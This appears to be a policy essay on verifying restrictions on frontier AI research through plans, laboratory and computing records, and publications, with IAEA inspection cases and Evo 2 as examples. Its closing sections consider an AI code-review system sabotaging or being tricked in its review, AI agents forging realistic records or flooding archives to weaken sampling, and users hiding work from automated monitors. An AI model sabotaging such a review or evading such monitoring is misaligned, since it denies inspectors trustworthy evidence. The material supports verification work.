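Nuclear inspectors have found mismatches between a facility's declared purpose and its design, and between its design and its attempted purchases. Iran declared in 2003 that a planned heavy-water reactor at Arak was for research and for making radioisotopes for medicine and industry. According to the IAEA, the drawings showed no hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material with remote arms, although a radioisotope producer needs them. Public reports also said that Iran was trying to buy such arms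 abroad. Iran then acknowledged plans for hot cells but said it could not design them until it knew what equipment it could buy. When inspectors produced purchase enquiries with precise specifications, Iran said it had based them partly on a foreign company's drawings from 1977. The omission did not settle the reactor's purpose. The design may have been unfinished, Iran may have had little interest in radioisotopes, or it may have left out the hot cells because they can also be used to separate plutonium.

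The other mismatch was a contract for equipment that exceeded its stated purpose. Iran had ordered a laser system to enrich uranium to between 3.5 and 7 per cent, but the IAEA's experts judged that the complete system could have produced highly enriched uranium. Iranian researchers said they had not understood this when they negotiated the contract, and the equipment they received could have produced only gram quantities. Customers sometimes buy more than they need, or follow a supplier's advice to do so, so excess capacity is a reason to ask for the correspondence behind the order.

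### Untidy but honest projects

The records of real projects are rarely fully consistent. Scientists exaggerate in grant applications and then work on what interests them. They borrow equipment, miss deadlines and change the question after a pilot run fails. Minutes may record a decision without the arguments behind it. Projects often stop because one person leaves.

An inspector needs to know whether such disorder is normal for the institute, and the simplest way to find out is to read the files of two or three of its other projects, chosen at random. If all of them lack minutes for the same year, the cause may be innocent, such as a secretary's illness. A gap found only in the large training run's files, such as a missing budget for its final months, needs an explanation. Some gaps could also conceal more than others. A missing progress report on enzymes leaves little room for an undeclared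 second use, but a missing record of who requested the extra 300 chips could hide one completely.

### The polonium experiments

The IAEA spent more than four years investigating a project whose documents could be explained by either disorganization or dishonesty. In September 2003 its inspectors noticed from the Tehran Research Reactor's records that scientists had irradiated bismuth samples there between 1989 and 1993. Irradiation turns some of the bismuth into polonium-210, an intensely radioactive substance whose heat can power a small battery. Polonium combined with beryllium is also a neutron source, which some nuclear weapon designs use to start the chain reaction. Iran did not have to report the bismuth, because it is not nuclear material, but the experiments took place in the same years as undeclared work on plutonium.

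Iran gave its account of the aim several times:

| Date | Source | Aim of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Letter from Iran | A study of polonium batteries, not neutron sources |
| January 2004 | Two of the scientists | Only the chemical separation of polonium, and batteries |
| February 2004 | Iranian officials | Also part of a study of neutron sources, which Iran could not buy abroad |
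| March 2004 | Written reply from Iran | No intention to make a neutron source |
| May 2004 | Iranian officials | Pure polonium on a laboratory scale, with batteries as a possible use |
| January 2008 | Iran's answers to the IAEA | Basic research into extraction, with batteries as a possible use |

The February statement is hard to reconcile with those before and after it. Iranian officials may have been guessing about a project that had ended more than a decade earlier, or they may have admitted something that others then withdrew. They also told the IAEA that few records remained and that they could not document the project's purpose, though Iran did supply an approval document from the research centre's management that mentioned the possible applications.

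Iran's fullest early defence is in the IAEA's *Communication of 5 March 2004 from the Permanent Mission* (2004). Iran had given the inspectors a 41-page document on the experiments. Iran stated that scientists had irradiated only two samples, of 0.5 and 1.5 grams, had tried and failed to extract polonium from the first, and had thrown the second away. The project ended when the chemist in charge left the country. Iran also submitted purchase records to show that it had not ordered beryllium along with the other supplies. These records are weaker evidence than they look, because a team that has not yet extracted polonium has no immediate use for beryllium, whatever it plans to do later. The small samples are better evidence, since they limit what the experiments could have achieved.

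By November 2004 the IAEA had asked to see the original proposal. Iran replied that it could not find it and provided a copy that it certified as "correct accurate and authentic". Because Iran itself certified the copy, the certificate added no corroboration. The inspectors had no concrete information against Iran's account, but they remained "somewhat uncertain" that the stated purpose was plausible, because short-lived polonium sources have very few uses. Polonium-210 has a half-life of 138 days, so a battery has about 16 per cent of its original power after a year. A weapon's neutron source would fade just as fast, however. The short half-life therefore makes a practical battery project less likely without making a weapons project correspondingly more likely, and it would matter little to a chemist who only wanted to learn how to extract polonium.

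The IAEA closed the question in February 2008, in paragraphs 20 to 24 of its report GOV/2008/4. Iran said that the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre had asked its scientists to suggest new projects, that one had proposed making polonium from bismuth, and that the centre's scientific advisory committee had approved the idea in 1988. It said the project was the scientists' own initiative and that the government had not ordered it. This time Iran supplied the literature searches behind the request, copies of the proposal, the committee's minutes and approval, and the complete reactor logbook for the period when the samples were in the reactor. The IAEA concluded that Iran's explanation of the content and scale of the experiments was consistent with its own findings and other information. It no longer considered the question outstanding at that stage, but would keep seeking corroboration.

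The logbook was the strongest part of this evidence because the reactor had been under IAEA safeguards for almost thirty years and the inspectors themselves had found the bismuth entries. The other papers all came from one government organisation, and the fuller set arrived after the inspectors had explained their concerns. Someone writing a false proposal in 2007 could have made it agree with the logbook. But Iran had produced an approval document by 2004, and it is fairly common for an honest organisation to find more papers when pressed to search. The literature searches are the weakest evidence, since a chemist would have needed the same articles for a battery, a weapon or a thesis.

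The IAEA therefore had good grounds for accepting that two small samples went into the reactor and that the extraction failed. It had weaker grounds for judging why the centre approved the work, and its conclusion concerned the work's content and scale. The question also did not stay closed. *Breaking News Update on the Polonium Issue* (2014), a post critical of the agency on the blog Arms Control Law, gives a rough transcript of a Munich conference at which a journalist raised polonium. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, answered, "We would like to clarify this issue, too." The post treats the remark as a stock reply, and Amano cited no new evidence. An inspecting body could avoid such confusion by recording, when it closes a question, what evidence would reopen it.

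### The university's equipment

Paragraphs 8 to 18 of the 2008 report dealt with equipment at a technical university in Tehran. The former head of the Physics Research Centre, which was linked to the military, had bought or tried to buy items that could be useful for enriching uranium. Iran denied that any of them was for that purpose and said that he had acted for others because he was good at obtaining equipment despite sanctions.

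| Item | Stated use | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum equipment | Student experiments in coating and leak detection | Inspectors saw it |
| Magnets | Physics teaching | Discarded after use, according to Iran |
| Balancing machine | Measuring vibration in rotating parts | Inspectors saw it |
| 45 cylinders of fluorine, 2.2 kilograms each | Making plastic vessels more resistant to chemicals | Never delivered, according to Iran |
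| Mass spectrometer for uranium hexafluoride | Wanted by Iran's atomic energy organisation | Never delivered, according to Iran |

To support its claim that the equipment was for teaching, Iran provided manuals for the experiments and requests for funding, and let inspectors visit the laboratories. The funding requests are the most useful of these papers because they connect the department that wanted the equipment with the unusual buyer. For the magnets, they record a decision to approach the head of the research centre. The manuals and visits show that students could use the equipment, but they would be much the same if someone else had also borrowed it for centrifuges.

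The teaching purpose also does not explain every item on the list, since the fluorine was for the university's industrial office and the spectrometer was for the atomic energy organisation. The cylinders would have held 99 kilograms of fluorine, so an inspector would want to know how many vessels the university planned to treat.

The inspectors had outside evidence on a related question, the origin of the enriched uranium particles they had found at the university. Iran said the university's staff had repaired a pump for a man who was testing used centrifuge parts from Pakistan. The IAEA interviewed people involved in the repair, saw the pump and compared the particles with samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts, a source the university could not have arranged.

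The IAEA found Iran's answers about the purchases "not inconsistent" with the stated uses, a more cautious phrase than it used for polonium. It left the role of the Physics Research Centre for further inquiry. Iran had said in 2004 that the centre was set up to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the Ministry of Defence. It listed eleven activities for the IAEA but declined to list the equipment, citing security. Iran had removed the buildings by the time inspectors visited the site, so the inspectors could no longer verify what had happened there. Iran said it removed them because of a dispute between the ministry and the city over the land.

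Later findings made the centre look more suspect. In an annex on possible military work, the IAEA (2011) listed attempts by military-linked people and bodies to obtain nuclear equipment. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) cited information that activities in support of a possible military programme had begun within the centre's departments in the late 1980s and later moved to other bodies. Iran confirmed much of the information about the organisations but denied that any coordinated weapons programme had existed. The IAEA judged that, before the end of 2003, Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. According to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, which reproduces the assessment, the work did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies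 and acquiring certain relevant skills.

None of this shows that the balancing machine ever left the mechanical engineering department. The IAEA had no new information about procurement after 2011, and the university's papers may have been entirely accurate. But papers about five items could not establish what kind of organisation bought them. If an inspector at the protein institute finds that an outside company ordered the chips, the inspector should ask to see that company's other orders as well as the invoice.

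### Registering plans in advance

If the Tehran centre had lodged its polonium proposal with the IAEA in 1988, nobody could have wondered in 2004 when the scientists wrote it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes such advance registration for AI research. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, presents it as one of 28 mechanisms for checking that states obey limits on AI research. He sorts them by target:

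| Target | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence on known and on unknown targets, interviews, international search warrants, orders from leaders to comply, lie detection, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, monitoring of employees' devices, checks on chip design tools and on chip factories, signed statements from staff, registration of plans, review before publication, education of researchers, recordkeeping, tests for unexplained gains in models, controlled workplaces |
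| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and of training data, monitoring of inference, monitoring for experiments, limits on which models may run |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development and the spread of AI that can do AI research, securing existing algorithms and data |

Within each group the order reflects Scher's informal view of costs and benefits, and registration comes seventh among the twelve for declared organisations. He acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects, and automated review of code and inference to work best on declared ones. His ranking concerns forbidden research, but an inspector of an exempt run also has to judge whether the science is real. Reviewing code helps little with that, so plans and records are more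 valuable here than their ranking suggests. Signed statements are less useful than either. Scher would have five or more employees from different divisions periodically declare that no forbidden work is under way, but he thinks a highly competent cheat would defeat this.

Under the registration proposal, organisations and researchers whose work comes close to what is forbidden would submit their plans to the verification body before starting. Reviewers would identify plans likely to break the rules, and software would do much of the screening to avoid delay. American universities and drug companies already submit studies on human subjects and clinical trials for review beforehand, though Scher notes that those procedures are much slower than an automated one could be.

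He expects registration mainly to prevent accidents, such as a team starting restricted work because nobody had told it where the limit was. Registration also removes excuses. If forbidden research takes place after a plan is registered, either the reviewers wrongly cleared it or the researchers bypassed the procedure, which would itself be a flagrant violation. An engineer at the protein institute could no longer claim that unexplained experiments had always been part of the biology research.

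That reasoning depends on the plan being precise. If the institute registers "methods for efficient training on biological sequences", its engineers can do a lot of general-purpose work within the plan and point to the approval if an inspector objects. Honest laboratories also have a reason to be vague, because a detailed plan would reveal to reviewers, and perhaps to a rival state, what they hope to discover. The verification body would have to protect the plans well enough that scientists are willing to write them in detail.

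The registered plan needs to be more precise because useful experiments can be small. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett examined the algorithmic advances used in two large language models and found that researchers had developed about half of those advances with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing, or around 10²¹ FLOP. If the protein institute leaves 5 per cent of its run as an unexplained reserve, it has 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, enough for 25 experiments of that size. Each would fall below the reporting threshold if the institute ran it separately. The plan should therefore say what the reserve is for, and the institute should register any other use before it begins.

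Even when a plan is precise and honest, nobody can reliably predict what the research will lead to, as Scher himself points out. A method that lets a model handle longer proteins may also let a language model handle longer documents, and the biologists who propose it may not notice. If reviewers rejected every method with a possible general use, they would block much of the science the exemption is meant to protect. They could instead approve the work on condition that the institute reports any result that carries over to general-purpose models and pauses work on that result until the reviewers have examined it.

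## Laboratory and computing records

A registered plan shows an inspector what the institute intended to do. To find out what it did, the inspector needs the records that people made during the work, mostly for their own use. Engineers log experiments so that nobody repeats a failed one, and the software that allocates chips logs every job. Scher observes that research is hard enough that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so even forbidden research often leaves a paper trail.

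### Evo 2 as a baseline

To judge whether a file looks normal, an inspector needs an honest project to compare it with. One of the best documented is Evo 2, a DNA model built by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, with partners including Stanford University and Nvidia. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a February 2025 preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the ceiling in the draft agreement, so Evo 2 would have needed a carve-out. ESM3, a protein model, would also have been just over the limit at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but they class it as closed, so it is a poor baseline. For Evo 2, they released the models, the code for training and running them, and the training data.

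| Record | What an inspector could learn from it | Published for Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Whether engineers built tools that the biology does not need | The training code, and a file history for the finished model |
| Experiment logs | Which questions the team was trying to answer | Final scores from several comparisons, without the logs |
| Failed and abandoned runs | What the team tried before it settled on a design | Two rejected designs, in an appendix |
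| Job queue | Who asked for chips, how many and for how long | Not in the release |
| Data preparation notes | Why the team chose or excluded data | Sources, filters, counts and some dates |
| Meeting notes | Who set the priorities | Not in the release, but a statement lists who did which task |
| Error reports | Whether the run went as described | General remarks on engineering problems |
| Correspondence with laboratories that test predictions | Whether anyone was waiting for the results | Not in the release |

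The release documents its data most thoroughly. The team downloaded 16,704 genomes of animals, plants, fungi and related organisms from a US public database on 31 May 2024, and kept 15,032 after removing near-duplicates and poor sequences. An inspector could repeat much of this work, because the Arc Institute does not control the database. The team also left out viruses that infect these organisms, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous ones. Outsiders can test that claim on the model itself, which predicts the DNA of those viruses badly, but they could not do this for a closed project. *The time window before biological AI spreads* uses Evo 2 to argue that inaccessible datasets leave outsiders unsure what a model can do.

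The release gives much weaker evidence of how the work went from day to day. The file history of Arc Institute's *savanna_evo2_40b*, the download page for the largest model, has 19 entries, all by one contributor who was uploading and renaming files. NVIDIA's *bionemo-evo2*, the documentation for a partner's version of the software, warns that the smallest model loses accuracy in one number format, but does not show when or how anyone found the fault. These gaps are not suspicious, since scientists rarely publish their job queues, but they mean that the public baseline covers only part of what an inspector would request. Before any dispute arises, the verification body could fill the gaps by asking a few laboratories to open their complete private records of past projects.

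Evo 2 also shows why a second use can be hard to detect. Its team developed a new model design that ran up to three times as fast as well-optimised transformers on sequences of a million letters. Biologists have good reason to want this speed because genomes are very long, but a developer of language models would also want it for long documents. Brixi and colleagues published the design openly, but in a closed project's log the same measurement would be consistent with both genuine biological research and an undeclared second use. A biologist would find it much harder to explain a speed test on English prose.

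### Fixing the set of records

The first task is to settle which records will exist, ideally before the run begins. The institute should list every place where it keeps code, logs, notes and correspondence, and report each month how many entries each contains. Otherwise it could wait to hear the inspector's questions before deciding which records to write or discard. This doubt applied to Iran's polonium papers but not to the reactor logbook.

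Scher proposes requiring organisations that do sensitive work to keep an auditable record of important activities, including meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and to give inspectors selected records on request. The same requirement would suit this step. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors similar access to facility records. Scher thinks keeping such records would be easier to introduce than resident auditors, and probably more acceptable, but would give weaker evidence. Because the organisation writes and stores the records itself, he suggests comparing them with something outsiders can verify, such as a released product, which for the protein institute would be the finished model.

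A signed ledger offers more protection against later changes. Whenever an engineer changes the code, software computes a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file. The engineer's account signs the hash, and an outside body stores it with the date. The institute can keep the code secret until an audit but cannot rewrite it undetected. Scher cites a 2019 cryptographic escrow for treaty declarations, designed by Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten, that allows step-by-step verification.

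A time stamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, not that it is true. Someone who stages a project from the beginning can write false notes on the right days and have them all stamped. The institute could also deposit two versions of a document and later produce whichever suited it, so each record needs a single numbered place in the ledger. Someone outside the institute should also control the clock used for the stamps.

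### Choosing the sample

If the institute chooses which records the inspector reads, it will naturally offer its best ones. With a numbered list, the inspector can draw at random instead. Let p be the share of records with an inconsistency that the inspector would notice, and n the number of records drawn:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of records with a detectable inconsistency | Chance of finding one in 100 records | Records needed for a 95 per cent chance |
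|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 87 per cent | 149 |
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent | 299 |
| 0.2 per cent | 18 per cent | 1,497 |

A sample of 100 is therefore a reasonable test for careless staging and a poor one for a few careful changes.

The calculation holds only if the list is complete, because nobody can draw a record that the institute never wrote or never listed, and if the inspector recognises every inconsistency in the sample. If the inspector notices only half of them, a 2 per cent share of false records is as hard to detect as a 1 per cent share, and the chance of finding one falls from 87 to 63 per cent. The calculation also requires the inspector to draw each record separately. If the inspector instead draws ten folders of ten records, and all the false records are together in 2 per cent of the folders, the chance of finding one is only 18 per cent, although the inspector still reads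 100 records. The formula is for an archive much larger than the sample, and in a small archive the chance is slightly better.

Honest records contain mistakes too, so an inconsistency does not by itself show deception. Suppose 2 per cent of records are inconsistent in staged projects and 1 per cent in honest ones. An inspector reading 100 records would find at least one inconsistency in 87 per cent of staged projects and 63 per cent of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The kind of inconsistency matters far more than its presence. A misspelt protein name is harmless, but a laboratory result dated before the sample arrived needs an explanation.

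Random sampling is also inefficient for finding a second use, which may involve only a handful of jobs. The inspector should add records chosen for a reason, such as every large job requested by the four engineers whom the biologists could not account for.

### Dates and cross-references

Git, the standard software for tracking code changes, takes the date of each change from the engineer's computer, and the engineer can set that date to anything. A hosting company's log of when the change arrived is better evidence if the company is independent of the declarant.

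Cross-references are harder to invent because several records have to agree. Brixi and colleagues published enough numbers to cross-check the training of Evo 2. They report that the main stage used 6.6 trillion letters in short stretches and then 1.1 trillion in longer ones, a total of 7.7 trillion, but a table in the same preprint gives 8.7 trillion. Two other calculations support the table. The main stage ran for 516,000 steps of 16.8 million letters each, which comes to 8.7 trillion. Adding the 600 billion letters of the final stage gives the 9.3 trillion reported for the whole run. The most likely explanation is a typing error in either the 6.6 trillion or the 1.1 trillion figure.

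Training a model of this size on a trillion letters, however, takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the protein institute's entire run. An inspector who found the same discrepancy in a declaration would have to resolve it, and would need the job queue to do so.

The FLOP figure for Evo 2 is what the standard formula gives for 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters. It describes the design rather than what the chips did, so it is not independent evidence either. For ESM3, the same formula gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP from the listed model size and data, less than half the listed total. The gap may exist because the developers trained on the data more than once, but outsiders would need the training logs to confirm this.

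A change partway through a run gives the inspector something more specific to check. Evo 2's developers stopped marking repetitive DNA in the model's input after the first 3 trillion letters. If the model read the same amount at every step, this happened around step 179,000. The code history should contain a matching change, and the job queue may show a restart. Anyone who fabricated the logs afterwards would have to make these records agree.

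At the protein institute, the inspector can compare the job queue with the data centre's bill for chip time. The main run takes about 344,000 chip-hours and the smaller ones 38,000. If the data centre charged for 400,000, about 18,000 are unaccounted for. At the declared speed, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in that time, enough that a single run of that size would be reportable. Crashes and idle chips could explain the difference, in which case the error reports should show roughly that much lost time.

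*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes similar accounting for whole data centres. Operators would keep a registry of what their chips did, and a verifier would re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The operator would then show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and most of the other methods they consider would be hard to protect against a determined cheat.

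Chips could also log their own activity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that these logs would reveal the most about how the chips are used, but that this method requires solving open technical problems and using chips from suppliers that a rival state may not trust. The paper also lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open problem.

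### One decision and the failed runs

Next, the inspector should pick one technical decision and follow it from the first suggestion to the finished model. The inspector must make the choice, because the institute could prepare a showpiece.

For example, Evo 2's developers had to decide how much weight the model should give to predicting repeated sequences, which make up much of the DNA of animals and plants. According to Brixi and colleagues, they trained two small models of 550 million parameters that differed only in that one gave repeated DNA full weight and the other gave it a tenth. They tested both on ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants that experts have labelled harmful or harmless. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random harmful variant as worse than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

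After 40,000 steps, the model with full weight scored 0.63 and the other scored 0.73. The first had not improved since step 30,000, so the developers stopped training it. They trained the second to 100,000 steps, where it reached 0.82, and used a weight of 0.1 in later work. The formula for training the final model uses the same weight.

This reasoning is complete and centres on a biological test, but an inspector would want the records behind it. The code history should show that the new weight was added before the second model started training. The job queue should show one run ending early, and somebody probably sent a message explaining why. The contribution statement credits the experiments to Garyk Brixi, so the inspector would know whom to ask why the team chose 0.1 rather than 0.2. An honest answer might be that other DNA models had used a similar method and nobody had time to test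 more values.

The abandoned run matters because published results leave out most failures. Evo 2's appendix describes another that used far more compute. The developers trained a model of 6.5 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion DNA letters from a mixture rich in whole genomes. It mostly did worse than a model trained on the regions around genes, so they used the second approach. The rejected model took about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP by the standard formula, so the verification body would already have a report of it under the draft agreement.

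Smaller failures are easier to hide, and honest engineers often delete files from failed runs to save disk space. The inspector should therefore start from the job queue, where a cancelled job usually leaves an entry even after its results are deleted, and ask what each of the largest cancelled jobs was for. Failed protein experiments do not reveal a second use, so the inspector should also look for failures that the declared biology work does not explain, such as an abandoned attempt to train on computer code.

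### Automated review

An active project produces more code and notes than a team of inspectors can read, and the institute will not want officials from a rival state reading all of it. Scher proposes that an AI system screen the code, and possibly the experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only findings that bear on compliance, such as the use of a new training algorithm, and would keep the rest confidential. Programmers already use automated tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and he expects developers could adapt some of these.

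He sees two difficulties. Outside inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review takes place every time, and the AI system must be good at the task, resist attempts to trick it and not sabotage the review. Scher and Thiergart think AI could one day check complex claims without exposing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably.

Checking purpose is a further difficulty, because software can recognise a forbidden method more easily than a suspicious use of a permitted one. The reviewers could give the system the registered plan and ask it to flag any work that the plan does not explain. This would produce many false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 50,000 code changes, inspectors would have 500 innocent changes to discuss with the engineers. They would also need to see the code behind at least some findings, because they could not judge from a one-line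 report whether the system was right. Before relying on the system, they could test it with harmless code, deliberate violations and attempts to deceive it.

### Records written by AI agents

Everything so far assumes that a person wrote the code and the notes, or at least knew what was in them. This assumption is unsafe when the work can be done by AI agents, which are models that write code, run it and act on the results. In June 2026 Scher wrote that humans remained important in AI research, but the leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' work. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research and development, "perhaps all of it", by the time an agreement takes effect. His forecast does not cover laboratory biology, but much of the protein project is the same kind of engineering.

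A signed code change shows which account submitted it, not that a person did the work or understood it. Honest laboratories will use agents too, so machine-written notes are not in themselves a sign of deception. But agents also make convincing records easier to forge. A forger once had to invent months of failed experiments and keep the dates consistent, whereas an agent could draft them in a night, including realistic spelling mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a notebook of failed experiments had a likelihood ratio of 4. If agents made such notebooks three times as common in staged projects, the ratio would fall to 1.3.

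Agents could also weaken random sampling without forging anything. Suppose an archive has 10,000 records, of which 200 are inconsistent. If agents add 90,000 routine entries, the share of inconsistent records drops from 2 to 0.2 per cent, and the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one of them falls from 87 to 18 per cent. The inspector can prevent this by sampling each kind of record separately, so that automatic test reports do not crowd out meeting notes. Automated review also helps, because it can cover the whole archive.

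AI agents can leave a new kind of evidence in their logs, which may contain the instructions they received, the files they opened, the commands they ran and the errors that occurred. The instructions are especially useful for judging purpose, because people have to tell an agent what they want. An engineer might describe an experiment in a meeting as "testing efficiency" but ask the agent to check whether the method also works on English text. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people, so inspectors might obtain these logs more easily than private messages.

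The logs are most valuable if an outside company runs the agent and keeps its own copy. If the institute runs the agent on its own chips, it can edit or delete the logs. Scher also warns that users may disguise forbidden work from automated monitoring, and that running a model takes relatively few chips, so someone could do the incriminating work elsewhere.

As written records become easier to produce, correspondence with the laboratories that test the predictions becomes more important. An AI agent can write both sides of an exchange about an enzyme, but a genuine exchange should also refer to things an inspector can go and see. The partner laboratory should have received the samples, paid for the chemicals and kept some of the enzyme in a freezer.

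## Publications and the use made of results

If a partner laboratory tests the protein model's predictions, somebody will usually want to publish the results. The institute cannot quietly alter a publication the way it could alter a notebook, because journals, databases and readers keep copies. But most of the relevant papers appear only after the inspector has approved or refused the run.

| Question | Evidence before the run | Evidence afterwards |
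|---|---|---|
| Does the team have a history with this problem? | Earlier papers and deposited data | None needed |
| Does anyone else want the answer? | Other groups' papers on the same problem | Use of the model by outsiders |
| Did the run answer the declared question? | None | Papers and laboratory tests |
| Did the answer need a run of this size? | Results from the smaller runs | The full model's results beside those of the smaller ones |

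### The team's earlier work

A group that has published on bacterial enzymes for ten years has an obvious reason to want a model of them, and it could not have created that record after hearing about the exemption. If the team's papers are all about language models, the inspector should ask who is providing the biological expertise.

A change of subject, however, is only weak grounds for suspicion. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) examines XSEDE, an American programme that gave scientists time on supercomputers. Researchers who received a larger share of the computing they needed wrote more papers, and their most exploratory papers went further into topics that were new to them. An honest team may therefore change subject because it has just obtained a large cluster.

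Co-authors from other institutions are useful because they have usually seen some of the data and keep their own drafts and messages. Their absence means little unless such collaboration is normal in the field. It is normal at ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile run by partners from several continents. *ALMA Publication Statistics* (Stoehr, Díaz Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the papers had authors from more than one partner region. Referees are less useful because they read the manuscript and seldom see the raw records. But the journal keeps their reports and the submission date, and the institute cannot alter either.

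Results from one run can also help an inspector decide about the next. When researchers asked XSEDE for more computing time on a project, reviewers checked that the earlier allocation had led to some progress. A treaty agency could do the same, and could limit an institute with no record to a smaller run at first.

### How treaty bodies use the literature

IAEA analysts check states' declarations against scientific papers and patents. El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014), in *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*, explain that the analysts use this literature to learn what technology a state has, forecast what it may develop and trace who works with whom. El Gebaly and colleagues tested software that maps links between authors and institutions, using the IAEA's own database of nuclear literature, two commercial databases and worldwide patent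 records, but were still developing the method from case studies.

According to Arms Control Today, the IAEA began investigating Egypt after examining open publications in which current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had described work that suggested undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004 and then carried out inspections. Goldschmidt (2009) lists some of what Egypt had failed to declare, including 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and 9.5 kilograms of imported thorium compounds. Egypt replied that it and the IAEA had interpreted its obligations differently, and that its nuclear activities were strictly peaceful.

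The Egyptian papers were good evidence that the work had taken place but much weaker evidence of its purpose. If anything, they slightly favoured Egypt's explanation, because people working on a secret weapon do not normally publish. At the protein institute, the equivalent would be a conference paper in which one of the four unexplained engineers describes training a language model on the same cluster. The inspector should therefore search for everything the staff have published, not only the papers the institute lists.

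Scher thinks the IAEA's practice of monitoring scientific literature would carry over easily to public AI research, though he expects it to work mainly against people who break the rules openly. A careful declarant could also plant papers for inspectors to find. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, treats deliberate falsehoods in that literature as a risk to this kind of monitoring.

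Analysts also look for papers that stop appearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that the United States must be working on a bomb in secret. But American physicists had begun to withhold such papers in 1940, before their government had decided to build a bomb, because they feared helping Germany. A reader in 1940 could have inferred from the missing papers that the physicists thought the subject dangerous, but not how far the work had gone. Flyorov also had an unusually clear signal, since many prominent physicists in one country had stopped publishing on the same subject. A single institute may stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as a failed grant application.

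The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, but since 1987 its parties have agreed to exchange yearly declarations, which cover publications. States are encouraged to publish research related to the treaty and are asked to describe their publication policy on one form. On another, they are asked to list each biodefence laboratory's papers from the past year. Only about half of the parties send in declarations in a typical recent year, and a state can mark a form "nothing to declare", so fewer still give details about publications. Nobody checks the lists, but similar lists could be more useful under an AI treaty if its inspectors compared them with the registered plans.

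### How often honest projects publish nothing

An inspector who finds no papers needs to know how common this is among genuine projects. The closest comparison is XSEDE, whose scientists also had to justify their computing to reviewers. Boudou and McKeon looked for papers from 1,063 grants made between 2015 and 2022. They found some for 720 and none for 230. For another 112 they could not reliably identify the lead researcher in the publication database, and one grant had papers they could not assign to it. Excluding those 112, they found no papers for about 24 per cent of the grants.

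That figure is probably somewhat high, because Boudou and McKeon relied on researchers to acknowledge XSEDE in their papers or report the papers to XSEDE, and the most recent grants had had only about two years to produce anything. The figures on delay are better for telescopes, because librarians at the large observatories track which observations each paper uses. Patat, Boffin and colleagues (2018) studied the European Southern Observatory's telescopes in *The ESO Survey of Non-Publishing Programmes*.

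| Facility | Projects without a paper | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| XSEDE supercomputers, grants from 2015–2022 | 24 per cent | Not measured |
| ALMA, data from 2011–2021 | About 40 per cent from the project's own team, 30 per cent from anyone | Median of 2.1 years from receiving the data to the team's first paper |
| European Southern Observatory, 2006–2013 | 47 per cent, or 41 per cent after corrections to the records | Half of the papers within 3.5 years of the award of telescope time, 95 per cent within 10 |

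Biologists who train models may publish faster than astronomers. Evo 2's developers downloaded many of its training genomes in May 2024 and released their preprint the following February. But they were a well-funded team with a successful model, and an inspector will also encounter slower teams and failed models.

These figures limit how much silence can count against a declarant. Three years after ALMA delivered the data for projects from its 2019 call, only about 30 per cent had led to a paper from their own team, so 70 per cent of these honest projects were still silent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a staged project never publishes anything. The likelihood ratio of silence for staging over honest science is then

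1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4

With the XSEDE figure of 24 per cent, the ratio would be about 4. The true ratio is lower in both cases, since a competent cheat would publish something. A lack of publications is even weaker evidence of an undeclared second use, because the biologists in that case are sincere and publish as often as they would anywhere else.

An institute without papers will often say that it is still working on them. Patat and colleagues had the same answer from many astronomers and found a way to check it. Let f be the share of programmes that will eventually publish, and C the share of those that have done so by now. Among the programmes that are still silent, the share that will publish later is

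f × (1 − C) ÷ (1 − f × C)

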